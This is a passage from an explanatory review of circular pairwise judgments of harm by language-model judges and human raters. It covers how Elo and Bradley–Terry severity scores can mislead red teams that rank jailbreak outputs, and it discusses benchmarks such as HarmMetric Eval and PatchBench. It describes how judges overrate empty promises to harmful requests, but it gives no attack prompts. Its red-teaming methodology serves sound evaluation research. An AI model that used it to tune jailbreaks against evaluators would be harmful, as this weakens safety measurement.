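| 500 emergency patients | 2.5% (0.895) | 4.0% (0.896) | 4.5% (0.897) |

In every set, Llama had the fewest circles and Qwen had the most repeatable ranking. This includes a fourth set of 325 single adults, where Llama's rate of circles was 1.8%. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that choosing a judge on one measure can be misleading. That is sound advice, but Qwen's lead in repeatability is clear only for the families in this table. The three models were nearly tied for the emergency patients, and each figure comes from a single pair of runs.

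These circles include the effects of position bias, because the judges saw each pair in one random order. The models also sometimes named one person in the verdict and argued for the other in the explanation. Pokharel and colleagues used another language model to extract the final decision from each reply, which may have introduced further errors.

The percentage of circular triples stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew. Pokharel and colleagues contrast this with their equally spaced Bradley–Terry model, in which the percentage falls as the number of cases grows. They conclude that the judges' errors do not depend on the distance between cases in the way the model assumes.

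Their test can't support that conclusion. They made the shorter lists by drawing cases at random from the full list. Every triple is equally likely to end up in such a sample, so the expected percentage is the same at any length, whatever the judge does. Even a judge that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly would produce a flat line. In their theoretical model, the percentage falls only because longer lists cover a wider range of need.

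Because the line is flat, a red team can estimate the percentage of circular triples in a large set of outputs by comparing every pair in a small random sample.

### Noise, bias and stable circles

Noise and position bias seem to account for most of the circles in the tests that showed each pair in both orders. Brocai and Becker found almost no circles when they counted only verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped, and GPT-4-Turbo's stable verdicts were non-transitive on one instruction in 217. But both tests asked about each pair only a few times, so they could not detect preferences that are circular on average but vary from one answer to the next.

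Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such preferences by asking many more times. Seven open models, including GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 4 31B, compared all pairs of 50 items on each of four tasks. The tasks were to judge which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers showed the models each pair in four wordings and both orders, and sampled several answers each time.

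Chawla and colleagues then measured how far the win rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and B beats C. For comparison, they simulated votes from a single score per item, allowing any curve relating score gaps to win rates. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real votes violated the condition by more than noise would explain. They still found violations when they looked at one wording and one order at a time, so neither wording nor order can be the whole cause.

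A violation of this condition need not be a circle, as the 90/90/60 case shows, but some violations were. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model holds several consistent orders and uses one of them to answer each question, so a single judge behaves like Condorcet's group of raters. A statistical model with several orders often predicted held-out comparisons better than one with a single set of scores. They found the equivalent of about four orders in GPT-OSS 20B's choices about whom to sacrifice, and 2.6 in human votes on the same kind of dilemma. For Gemma 4 31B, they found only one order on the sacrifice dilemmas and both factual tasks, but about three for jokes.

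Several orders can also reflect confusion. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest of the 50 cities in two of its orders and 41st in the main one, which no difference in values could explain. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared between related comparisons could also look like several orders.

If a judge switches between consistent rankings, its win rates for A over B, B over C and C over A can add up to at most 200%, as with a group of consistent raters. If it gives each of these verdicts 90% of the time, the total is 270%, so it must be contradicting itself within a single way of ranking, perhaps by changing criteria from pair to pair.

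Stable violations of transitivity also occur in moral judgments, which are closer to judgments of harm. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) had models compare violations of different moral principles, grouped by severity. In the most severe group, Llama 4 broke transitivity on the same three principles whichever situation it read first, so swapping the order would not have removed the violation. With the situations in their original order, GPT-5.2's choices in that group fitted a single ranking.

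## What comparisons of harmful outputs have shown

No published study appears to have measured how often people or language models make cyclic judgments about which AI outputs are more harmful, such as judging A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. The known rates for language-model judges come from general tasks, such as choosing the better of two answers to an instruction. The closest evidence on harm comes from related subjects, such as the crimes compared in Thurstone's work and the moral principles that language models compared. Several large sets of harm judgments exist, but some are designed in ways that make cycles impossible, and nobody seems to have looked for cycles in the others. Researchers have instead measured how well raters and judges agree, and how well automated methods separate harmful answers from harmless ones.

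### Three answers in a list

In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had 17 pairs of students rank the answers of three small models (Mistral, MPT and StableLM) by harmfulness. Each pair gave 60 prompts to all three models, and 984 prompts remained after data cleaning. The students gave harmless answers a 0 and ranked harmful ones from 1 to 3, with 3 the most harmful. Their instructions covered discrimination, offensive content, leaked personal information, and encouragement of violence, crime or behaviour such as bullying. The instructions left out misinformation because judging it takes outside knowledge.

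The students scored each answer from 0 to 3, so their ratings could not form a circle in which A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. If they had compared the same answers two at a time, the 984 triples would have given a fairly precise estimate of how often such circles occur, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points if the true rate were 5%.

The three models could still have formed a circle across the 984 prompts, as in Condorcet's paradox, with each judged more harmful than one of the others. They did not, because StableLM was judged less harmful than both Mistral and MPT. The students found 49% of StableLM's answers harmful, compared with 58% for Mistral and 61% for MPT.

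Atil and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B to rate the same answers. They compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap, which is based on how many items two rankings share in their top one, top two and so on, and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. The overlap was 0.53 to 0.60 between the models and the students, and 0.70 to 0.79 among the models. Asking the models to reason first changed their overlap with the students by at most 0.02.

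These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. If every depth counts equally, two random orders of three answers have an average overlap of 0.67. Harmless answers have no rank, which changes that baseline, so a score of 0.53 is not necessarily worse than chance. It is safer to compare the scores with each other. Two of the researchers also rated 85 of the prompts as experts, with these results:

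| Who rated the 85 prompts | Overlap with the experts | Overlap with the students |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.66 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Atil and colleagues conclude that the judges do not match people. In support of this, all three judges agreed with the experts less than the students did. But Claude agreed with the students as closely as the experts did, so the gap between people and the best judge was small by that measure. The judges also found fewer answers harmful than the students did.

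The average ratings in this study do not measure severity, because the only harmful answer to a prompt gets a 1 however harmful it is, while the worst of three mildly harmful answers gets a 3.

### Toxic comments in pairs

For a machine-learning competition in 2021–22, Jigsaw, a Google team that works on threats to open societies, had professional raters compare about 14,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The raters saw two comments at a time and marked the more harmful one, using their own idea of toxicity. Competitors had to give every comment a single score and were graded on the share of the raters' verdicts that their scores matched. According to Jarvislabs' *Build a Toxic Comment Classifier with RoBERTa and PyTorch Lightning*, a tutorial for competitors, the test data contained about 200,000 verdicts, and the dataset identifies which rater gave each one.

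People, not AI systems, wrote these comments, but the data are well suited to a search for circles. Each comment received an average of about 29 verdicts, and several raters often judged the same pair. Because the raters are identifiable, an analyst could look for circles in one person's verdicts as well as in the majority's.

Circular triads might be scarce, however. If all 200,000 verdicts were on different pairs, drawn at random, about 3,900 triples of comments would have all three pairs compared. With three verdicts per pair, only about 140 would. The comparisons would still form more than 50,000 independent loops, but nearly all of these would be longer than a triangle, so the cyclic share would be far more informative than a count of triads.

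Jigsaw acknowledges that raters sometimes ordered the same pair differently, but its description does not give a rate. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) used the data to compare machine-learning models and examine their mistakes. Nobody seems to have published a count of circular comparisons, although competitors may have counted them for their own use.

The competition's scoring rule suggests a way to separate conflicting verdicts from circles. Suppose three raters judge every pair of three comments, and the majorities are 2 to 1 on each pair and form a circle. Answering each pair separately makes it possible to agree with every majority and match six of the nine verdicts, or 67%. Answers based on a single score for each comment can agree with only two of the majorities, so they match at most five verdicts, or 56%. Without a circle, they could also reach 67%. The gap between the two limits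 is therefore the agreement lost by forcing the verdicts into one ranking, while the shortfall from 100% to 67% comes from raters disagreeing on the same pair. Chance can widen the gap, especially when many pairs have only one verdict.

Any search for circular judgments should also analyze harmless comments separately. Jigsaw notes that people often choose at random when neither comment is toxic, and agree much more when one is clearly worse. A high rate of circular judgments across the whole dataset could therefore come mostly from random choices between comments that nobody found harmful.

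### Pairs collected for safety training

Developers also collect harm comparisons to train models. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) released *PKU-SafeRLHF*, which contains 265,000 answers to 44,600 prompts, along with 166,800 comparisons. Many pairs have separate labels for which answer is more harmful and which is more helpful. Twenty-eight workers annotated the data jointly with AI, so an intransitive cycle in the comparisons could come from the people, the AI or the way their judgments were combined.

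Whether the data could contain circles depends on how the pairs overlap. Each prompt has about six answers, which make 15 possible pairs. If 166,800 is the number of distinct pairs, there are nearly four per prompt. If four pairs were drawn at random from the 15, about 18% of prompts would have a triple with all three pairs compared, which would make thousands of triples. But *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) gives the size of the dataset as 83,400 entries of two answers each, exactly half the larger figure. The larger figure may count the judgments of harm and helpfulness separately. In that case there are fewer than two pairs per prompt on average, and a prompt with only two pairs cannot have a circle. Grouping the released pairs by prompt would show whether circles are possible.

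Ji and colleagues report no count of circles in their main results. They used the data to train a "cost model", which gives each answer one number, positive if the answer is harmful and negative if it is harmless. People tended to grade answers with higher numbers as less safe, and zero fell close to the boundary they drew between safe and unsafe. This is good evidence that one number can mark the boundary, but weaker evidence about severity, because a model that gives each answer one number could not reproduce a circle even if the raters' comparisons contained one.

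The dataset also grades harmful answers on three levels, which offers another check on consistency.

- Minor harm is short-lived, affects individuals and needs no outside help.
- Moderate harm usually breaks the law and calls for government or professional intervention.
- Severe harm often affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair.

If raters judged a minor answer more harmful than a severe one, pairwise comparison and severity grading would contradict each other even if the comparisons contained no cycle. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on these severity levels, and it recognized 85% of the moderate cases and 64% of the severe ones, but only 47% of the minor ones. Minor harm may therefore be the hardest level to grade consistently, although the classifier may have had fewer examples of it.

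Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the source of the students' prompts, has about 160,000 comparisons. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) describes how, for the harmlessness part, people tried to get harmful replies from a model and chose the more harmful one. Each choice was between two replies at one point in a conversation, so the pairs don't share replies in the way a loop requires. The cyclic share would therefore be zero whatever the raters thought.

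The two datasets also differ in what their pairs contain. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer in a large sample of pairs as safe or unsafe. The table is derived from the percentages reported in that paper.

| Pairs | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers unsafe | 82% | 5% |
| One safe and one unsafe | 16% | 10% |
| Both answers safe | 2% | 85% |

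In most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, people therefore judge which of two harmful answers is worse, which is a question about severity. In most of the HH-RLHF pairs in this sample, they choose between two safe answers, and the choice may be close to arbitrary. The labels come from a small model and surely include mistakes, but mistakes alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference between the datasets.

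Both datasets compare answers only within a prompt, as Atil and colleagues did. No comparison links a stalking guide to a scam email, for example, so the comparison graph has thousands of separate pieces. Raters seem most likely to switch criteria, and so produce a circle, when they compare answers to different prompts. Even comparing every pair of answers within each prompt could therefore miss most of the circles a red team would find when ranking all its outputs together.

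### Elo scores for hate speech

Akben and Satko (2025), in *Advancing Harmful Content Detection in Organizational Research*, asked GPT-4o-mini which of two texts was more harmful and turned its answers into Elo ratings. They used 1,000 workplace emails, half of which contained microaggressions they had inserted, and a public hate speech dataset of 24,802 texts. They repeated each test 100 times on random samples of 200 texts.

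The Elo ratings identified harmful texts more accurately than asking a language model to classify each text directly. Accuracy rose from 73% to 81% on the emails and from 78% to 86% on hate speech. On the emails, the direct method was very cautious. It was right on 98% of the emails it flagged but missed half the microaggressions. The Elo method found 82% of the microaggressions and was right on 82% of the emails it flagged. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a more balanced cutoff, which does not require pairwise comparison.

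Akben and Satko compared each text with a random selection of others. They cited "Elo's transitivity principle" to justify skipping the remaining pairs, but Elo assumes transitivity and cannot establish it. Comparing each text with several others normally creates loops of comparisons, as in the Elo rankings of Canesse and colleagues, so Akben and Satko could have checked their answers for circles. The accuracy figures cannot replace that check because they depend only on whether harmful texts score above harmless ones. Three hateful texts could beat each other in a circle without lowering accuracy.

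The ranking section of *Cannot See the Forest for the Trees* (2025), a paper on harmful outputs, describes HodgeRank alongside Elo and Rank Centrality, two other methods for turning comparisons into scores, but gives no figure for HodgeRank's residual.

### Scores for single answers

Many evaluators judge each answer separately, so their judgments cannot form a cycle. Their mistakes still matter for comparisons, because an evaluator that applies the wrong criteria for harm can still rank answers consistently.

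*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 methods for judging whether an answer is harmful. It counts an answer as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. Each harmful prompt comes with four harmful answers and eight that the paper counts as harmless. Of these eight, three are safe, three are harmful answers to unrelated prompts, one repeats the prompt, and one says something like "Sure, here is a guide" but gives no guide.

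A method gets half a point on a prompt if all four harmful answers score above all three safe ones. It gets another half point if the harmful answers also score above all five irrelevant or useless ones, or a quarter point if the lowest harmful score ties with the highest of those five. The table gives the average over all prompts, followed by separate scores for two kinds of harmless answer. The StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and PAIR methods are instructions for a language-model judge, here GPT-4o.

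| Method | Overall | Irrelevant answers | Empty promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (word overlap) | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.976 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.750 | 0.864 | 0.632 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.730 | 0.793 | 0.506 |
| PAIR | 0.507 | 0.611 | 0.086 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.436 | 0.754 | 0.299 |

The best existing method was ROUGE-1, which measures how many words of a known harmful answer appear in the new one. An answer that promises harmful content without giving any is too short to contain many of those words, so it scores low. This helps on the benchmark, but a red team often has no known harmful answer to compare against.

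The existing judge prompts did worse mainly because they overrated empty promises. The JailbreakBench judge gave empty promises an average score of 0.961 out of 1, although its instructions said to treat them as harmless. For a request for help stealing a neighbour's puppy, it scored an empty promise higher than an answer that described actual methods. The best existing judge prompt scored no higher overall than 0.75, the score a yes-or-no classifier would get if its only mistake was to flag empty promises as harmful.

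Yang and colleagues improved on these results with a small classifier, trained partly on ROUGE-1 scores, that scored 0.896 on the benchmark. On a separate set of human labels, it matched 82.9%, only slightly more than the 82.5% matched by the HarmBench classifier, which had scored just 0.436 on the benchmark. A low score on this benchmark therefore doesn't mean that a method is poor at ordinary classification.

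The benchmark also does not test severity. It uses only the lowest score among the four harmful answers, so a method could put those four in any order and get the same result.

### Where evaluators draw the line

The evaluators that Wan and colleagues compared also judged single replies. Eight evaluators judged the same 1,040 replies to one kind of attack. They were unanimous on 89% of the replies, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that a human annotator counted as harmful. Their agreement with the annotator, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.21 to 0.81.

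Some of these disagreements were errors, such as when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Others came from different ideas of harm. When a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two evaluators flagged the story for violence, while two others treated it as a parody that nobody would believe. Research papers often leave what they count as harm unstated. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

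Wan and colleagues distinguish whether a model did what the request asked from whether its output could cause harm, two questions that evaluators can mix up. In their annotation rule, they weigh these differently depending on the request. They count a reply about weapons or hacking as harmful if it gives steps, even if the steps would not work, but they count fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly do harm.

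This rule is sensible for yes-or-no verdicts, but it gives raters no way to compare a weapons guide that would fail with a fake news story that people might believe. A rater who has to choose may use different criteria for different pairs, which can make the rankings circular, as in the earlier example of two scam messages and a false health claim.

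## When Elo-style severity scores mislead

Elo-style scoring fits a single severity score per output to pairwise comparisons that may be inconsistent with one another. If the log-odds are additive, meaning the gap from output A to output C equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, it doesn't matter which pairs a red team compares or how often. Otherwise, those choices affect the scores and can reverse a ranking even when everyone's judgments stay the same.

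### The same judgments on different schedules

Suppose judges find output A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, each in about 73% of judgments (log-odds of 1). If the red team compares all three pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit gives the outputs equal scores. If it compares one pair a tenth as often as the other two, the fit gives a clear ranking, but the order depends on which pair the team compared less often.

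| Rarely compared pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 |
| A and C | 1628 | 1500 | 1372 |
| A and B | 1372 | 1628 | 1500 |
| B and C | 1500 | 1372 | 1628 |

When A and C are rarely compared, A scores about 256 points above C. These scores predict that A beats C in 81% of judgments, but A loses 73% of them. The pair has so few votes that a bad prediction for it barely lowers the likelihood, while the many votes for A over B and B over C push A's score above C's. When A and B are rarely compared instead, A gets the lowest score.

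HodgeRank has the same weakness if it weights pairs by their number of comparisons. It puts A 261 points above C in the first of these unequal schedules. The cyclic share also falls from 100% to 36%, which understates the conflict.

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever the log-odds are not additive, at least two schedules lead to different final Elo scores. The proof uses schedules without loops, where the scores can match every comparison exactly. If the red team compares only A with B and B with C, A ends up 2 units of log-odds above C, or 347 points. If it compares only A with B and A with C, A ends up 174 points below C. With three outputs, every other schedule puts the gap between A and C somewhere between these two values.

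This can happen even when the judgments don't form a circle. In the 90/90/60 case, if the red team skips the comparison between A and B, B scores 311 points above A, because B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time.

Unequal schedules are easy to create by accident. A red team might compare scams mostly with other scams and stalking guides mostly with other stalking guides, leaving few votes that compare the two kinds of harm. Some programs also choose pairs with similar ratings, which did better than random pairing in Haak and Schaer's simulation of texts with a true ranking. When judgments really do form circles, such a program keeps changing the schedule as the ratings change. Earlier research found that the ratings may then never settle, and Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the ratings' dependence on the schedule.

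### Duplicates in the pool

Comparing every pair equally often does not fully solve the problem, because the scores also depend on which outputs are in the pool. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that adding copies of an agent raises the Elo rating of any agent that beats it.

Suppose the pool contains A, C and ten near-identical versions of B, and the judges compare every pair equally often. A again finishes 256 points above C. A beats all ten versions of B, and all ten beat C, so the duplicates have the same effect as comparing the original B ten times as often. If the judgments were additive, the duplicates would not change the gap.

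Red teams are likely to have such duplicates, since a tester who finds a working jailbreak may reuse it with small changes. Balduzzi and colleagues instead propose Nash averaging, which adjusts for redundant entries. It treats the results as a game in which each player picks an agent, and weights the agents by how often an optimal strategy would pick them. Adding copies of an agent then doesn't change the results.

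### Small error bars around a wrong gap

Error bars shrink as votes accumulate, even when a single score per output does not fit the judgments. On the schedule where A and C rarely meet, with 10 votes on that pair and 100 on each of the others, the 95% interval for A's lead over C is 256 ± 96 points. With a hundred times as many votes on every pair, the interval narrows to 256 ± 10, although C still beats A in 73% of judgments between the two.

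The interval shows how precisely the votes determine the best-fitting scores for that schedule, but it doesn't account for the possibility that no scores fit. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the votes, doesn't help because the resampled votes have the same imbalance between pairs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes more generally that when preferences lack the structure Bradley–Terry assumes, it is unclear whether a fit recovers them.

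*AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot control policies, gives an example in which more data only increases confidence in the wrong order. One policy scores 0.85 on every trial. Another scores 1 on 70% of trials and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.70. The second policy wins 70% of their head-to-head comparisons, so Bradley–Terry ranks it higher despite its lower average.

A red team could make the same mistake if it ranked jailbreak methods by comparing sampled replies. A method that gets an extremely harmful reply 70% of the time and a refusal otherwise would outrank one that always gets a reply nearly as harmful. The ranking is correct if the question is which method more often produces the worse reply, but wrong if severity means average harm.

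### Stable ratings and the PatchBench review

Red teams sometimes stop collecting comparisons once the Elo ratings stop moving much. This is a reasonable way to decide how many comparisons to make, but it does not test whether the judgments are consistent. Hamilton and colleagues proved that any fixed schedule that connects all the outputs has exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero, however circular the judgments are.

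For PatchBench, Canesse and colleagues needed examples of real failures on which to test "patches", changes to a model's internal activity meant to stop it from giving a particular harmful answer. An automated classifier first selected replies that were unsafe and answered the request, and a language-model judge then compared them in pairs. The Elo ratings from these comparisons used a K-factor of 40 and became roughly stable after about 40 matches per reply.

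The K-factor largely determines how many matches a rating needs to settle. With K at 40, each match between similarly rated replies closes on average about 6% of the gap between a rating and its long-run value, so 40 matches close about 90% of it. If reply A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, their ratings would settle just as quickly, at equal values. Settled ratings still fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 60 points, because Elo gives the latest matches the most weight.

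People then reviewed the 200 highest-rated replies for each model and kept the 50 they considered most significant. This protects the benchmark against several faults in the ratings. Ranking errors within the top 200 do little damage, since the reviewers saw all 200 and didn't have to follow the ratings. They could also remove borderline replies that the classifier or the judge had overrated. Random fluctuation is a problem mainly near the cutoff, because a reply whose long-run rating is 120 points above the cutoff has only about a 2% chance of falling below it at any given time.

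Reviewers saw only the replies that reached the top 200, and on average about three-quarters did not. A reply could miss the cut because the judge consistently underrated its kind of harm, or because it happened to lose to a very common kind. The final set of 400 failures is 38.5% weapons, 36% cyber, and 25.5% crime, fraud and abuse. That mix partly reflects how the judge and the reviewers weighed different harms against each other, as well as how the models fail.

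These limitations are modest for PatchBench's purpose. Canesse and colleagues wanted to find clear failures to repair and used the ratings only to decide what to review first. The ratings would be much weaker support for a claim that one reply in the top 200 is more harmful than another.

### Transitivity as a reason to skip comparisons

The method that Akben and Satko published in June 2025 has no such review, and its ratings directly determine which texts count as harmful. Akben and Satko rely on transitivity to justify comparing each text with only a random sample of the others.

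Random selection of opponents justifies Elo scores better than transitivity does. Tang and colleagues proved, without assuming transitivity, that if every pair is equally likely to meet, Elo ranks players by their average win rate after enough matches. Texts that meet random opponents therefore get a meaningful order even if some judgments are circular, although the order is noisy if each text meets few opponents. Transitivity alone would not make the scores reliable if a design chose opponents unevenly, because the gaps between texts could still fail to add up.

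Interpreting the ratings is a separate problem. Akben and Satko convert them into scores from 0 to 1 that are meant to reflect how likely each text is to contain harmful content, relative to the others. But an average win rate depends on the mix of texts. Suppose a judge always picks a harmful text over a harmless one and guesses when both are of the same kind. A harmful text then wins 95% of its comparisons if a tenth of the sample is harmful, but only 55% if nine-tenths is, so a cutoff that works on one sample could fail badly on another.

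### Rankings whose gaps do not add up

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Elo* that real contests can be transitive without being additive. The players have a definite order, but the sizes of their advantages do not add up, and Elo can then get the order wrong. In their three-player example, the first player narrowly beats both of the others, and the second easily beats the third.

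The same pattern could arise with harm. Let A be a stalking guide, B a convincing scam email and C a clumsy version of the same scam. If 60% of raters think invasions of privacy are worse than fraud, A might beat both scams 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. Most raters then judge A worse than B and C, and B worse than C, so there is no cycle. But if each pair is compared equally often, B has more total wins, and a Bradley–Terry fit puts it 39 Elo points above A. HodgeRank also ranks B first.

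Without C, A would be 70 points ahead of B. The convincing scam overtakes the stalking guide only because the pool includes a weaker version of the scam for it to beat. A red team that keeps early drafts in the pool with finished outputs could inflate the finished outputs' scores this way.

Equal comparisons avoid this error if the judgments satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and B beats C. As Tang and colleagues note, the order by average win rate is then the true order. With an unequal schedule, even this condition is not enough. Suppose four outputs have these win rates:

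| | vs B | vs C | vs D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 60% | 96% |
| B | – | 55% | 95% |
| C | – | – | 60% |

A beats B, and it does better than B against both C and D. But if the red team compares only A with C, C with D, and B with D, B scores 371 points higher than A. This is because A narrowly beats C and C narrowly beats D, while B beats D by a wide margin. The three comparisons form no loop, so the scores fit them perfectly and the cyclic share is zero. In a simulation by Tang and colleagues, Elo sometimes ranked players in the wrong order even when their scores were confidently separated.

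Bertrand and colleagues' alternative gives each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. When every v is positive, the log-odds that i beats j are

v_i × v_j × (u_i − u_j)

The player with the higher strength is always the favourite, and the consistencies determine by how much. This model can fit the 90/90/60 case exactly. One solution gives A, B and C strengths of 1, 0 and −1, with a consistency of 4.88 for B and 0.45 for the other two. The products are 2.20 for each comparison with B and 0.41 for A over C, which match the data. An ordinary score cannot show that comparisons with B are clear while the one between A and C is close.

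The model was fitted to millions of games of online chess and tournament StarCraft II. The chess fit was fully transitive when it used only pairs of players who had met more than 80 times. The StarCraft fit was less transitive, even with more than 200 games per pair. Some contests therefore seem to have a definite order that additive scores describe poorly, but the evidence for this is stronger in chess than in StarCraft.

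The model gives each player only one strength and one consistency, so it also cannot describe a ranking in which only some of the players form a circle. Bertrand and colleagues proved that, apart from borderline cases, its predictions contain either no circle or a circle through every player. The earlier example of four outputs fits neither case, because A, B and C form a circle and D is below all of them. Giving each player more pairs of numbers solves this but makes the result harder to interpret as a ranking.

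### Adding the cyclic component to Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues took a different approach and used the Hodge decomposition to extend Elo. Ordinary Elo can reproduce a set of win rates only if the log-odds have zero curl. Their version, multidimensional Elo, keeps one rating r per player and adds an approximation of the cyclic component. In its simplest form, each player gets two extra numbers, u and v, and the log-odds that i beats j are

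r_i − r_j + (u_i × v_j − v_i × u_j)

The extra numbers place each player at a point on a plane. If A, B and C have equal ratings and are evenly spaced around a circle centred on the origin, the term in brackets favours A over B, B over C and C over A by the same amount, whereas the ratings alone would predict three ties.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival Go program called Zen. Zen and two of the AlphaGo versions had formed a cycle, in which each program beat one of the other two and lost to the other. One of those versions used only AlphaGo's value network, which evaluates positions, and the other used only its policy network, which suggests moves.

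| Match | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version over policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version over Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen over value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three matches, and the extended version got all three right. Part of this improvement comes from having more numbers to adjust, since the extended model has three for each program and eight programs form only 28 pairs.

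The extension predicts individual comparisons better, but it doesn't give a red team a better severity score. The rating r is still a single number fitted to the gradient component, so ratings published without the extra numbers have all the problems of ordinary Elo.

### Scores from separate pools

Elo-style scores have no natural zero. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French website where people vote between chatbots' answers, sets the average rating to 1000 after fitting the model, which changes none of the predictions. A score of 1000 therefore means average for that pool and does not indicate how good or harmful the pool is.

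Suppose two models each give three harmful replies, and a judge who compared all six would find them evenly spaced, one unit of log-odds apart. If the red team ranks each model's replies separately, with an average of 1500, it gets these scores:

| | Position on a common scale | Score in its own pool |
|---|---|---|
| Model X, mildest reply | 0 | 1326 |
| Model X, middle reply | 1 | 1500 |
| Model X, worst reply | 2 | 1674 |
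| Model Y, mildest reply | 3 | 1326 |
| Model Y, middle reply | 4 | 1500 |
| Model Y, worst reply | 5 | 1674 |

Model Y's mildest reply is more harmful than anything from model X, yet it gets the lowest score in the table. Collecting more votes within each pool would not reveal this. PatchBench has eight such pools, one per model. Canesse and colleagues don't compare ratings between models, but they keep 50 replies from each, so the eight sets may differ considerably in severity.

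The unit of the scale can also differ between pools. Two outputs that differ by 2 in log-odds are 347 Elo points apart. If the judge answers at random one time in five, the gap shrinks to 246 points, because random answers pull every win rate towards 50%. Two pools with different judges could therefore show different gaps for identical outputs. The same can happen with a single judge if one pool contains only scams, which are easy to compare, and the other mixes several kinds of harm.

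Setting both pools' average scores to 1500 solves neither problem. A red team has to compare more than one pair of outputs across the pools. A single cross-pool comparison is enough for a program to put all the outputs on one scale, but it doesn't complete a loop of comparisons between the pools, so the team can't check whether a different pair would have given a different result.

### When a single score is a sound summary

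A single score summarizes severity well when the red team compares all pairs about equally often or chooses them at random, and the cyclic share is close to what noise alone would produce. Even if additivity fails slightly, the scores then rank outputs by how often judges call them more harmful than another output from the same pool.

If the log-odds are nearly additive, the schedule also can't distort the scores much. With three outputs, changing how often the judges compare each pair can shift a gap by at most the curl of the triangle. In the circle with log-odds of 1, the curl is 3, so the gap between A and C can vary by up to 521 points. With a curl of 0.2, it can vary by only 35 points, which is less than the uncertainty in most red-teaming scores.

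A red team with votes on every pair can also remove the effect of an unequal schedule by fitting scores to the log-odds with equal weight on each pair. In the circle with log-odds of 1, this gives a three-way tie on any schedule. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses this kind of fit to define a score that remains meaningful when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Equal weighting makes the scores noisier, however, because a pair with ten votes counts as much as a pair with a thousand.

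Broad tiers often remain even when the cyclic component is large. In the four-output example, A, B and C form a cycle, and D loses to each of them by 3. The table gives the weighted HodgeRank scores, with D set to 0, when the red team compares one pair a tenth as often as the others.

| Rarely compared pair | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 3.00 | 2.75 | 0 |
| A and C | 3.86 | 3.00 | 2.14 | 0 |
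| A and B | 2.53 | 3.72 | 2.75 | 0 |

A moves from first place to third, but D stays at least 2.14 units (about 370 Elo points) below the others. A report that put A, B and C in one tier and D in a lower one would be correct on all three schedules. A more extreme schedule can still make these tiers wrong. If the red team compared only three pairs, D with A, A with B, and B with C, then C would score below D, although C beats D 95% of the time.

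Akben and Satko's results support using scores for broad distinctions. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on a cutoff, was 0.88 on both the workplace emails and the hate speech. In each case, a randomly chosen harmful text outranked a randomly chosen harmless one about 88% of the time.

The boundaries between tiers should come from the votes, because cutting a ranked list into equal parts can separate outputs that the judges could not tell apart. Okahara and colleagues' model can produce a "blockwise ranking", which divides the outputs only as finely as the data support. The analyst chooses an error rate, and the model keeps the expected proportion of wrong pairwise rankings at or below that rate.

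## What can be done when the cyclic part is large

If a red team's comparisons are more cyclic than noise would explain, the team can remove the cycles, use a model that includes them, or change what it asks the judges. Most research is on removing cycles, usually to make language models better at general tasks rather than to measure harm.

### Removing the cycles

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Judge*, remove cycles from a judge's verdicts before using the verdicts to train a language model. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the judge compares every pair. A program then turns the verdicts into scores in three steps:

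1. Draw a link from the winner to the loser of each pair, and leave out ties.
2. Delete the smallest set of links that leaves no cycle. With ten answers or fewer, the program can find this set by exhaustive search. Longer lists need an approximation.
3. Score each answer by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

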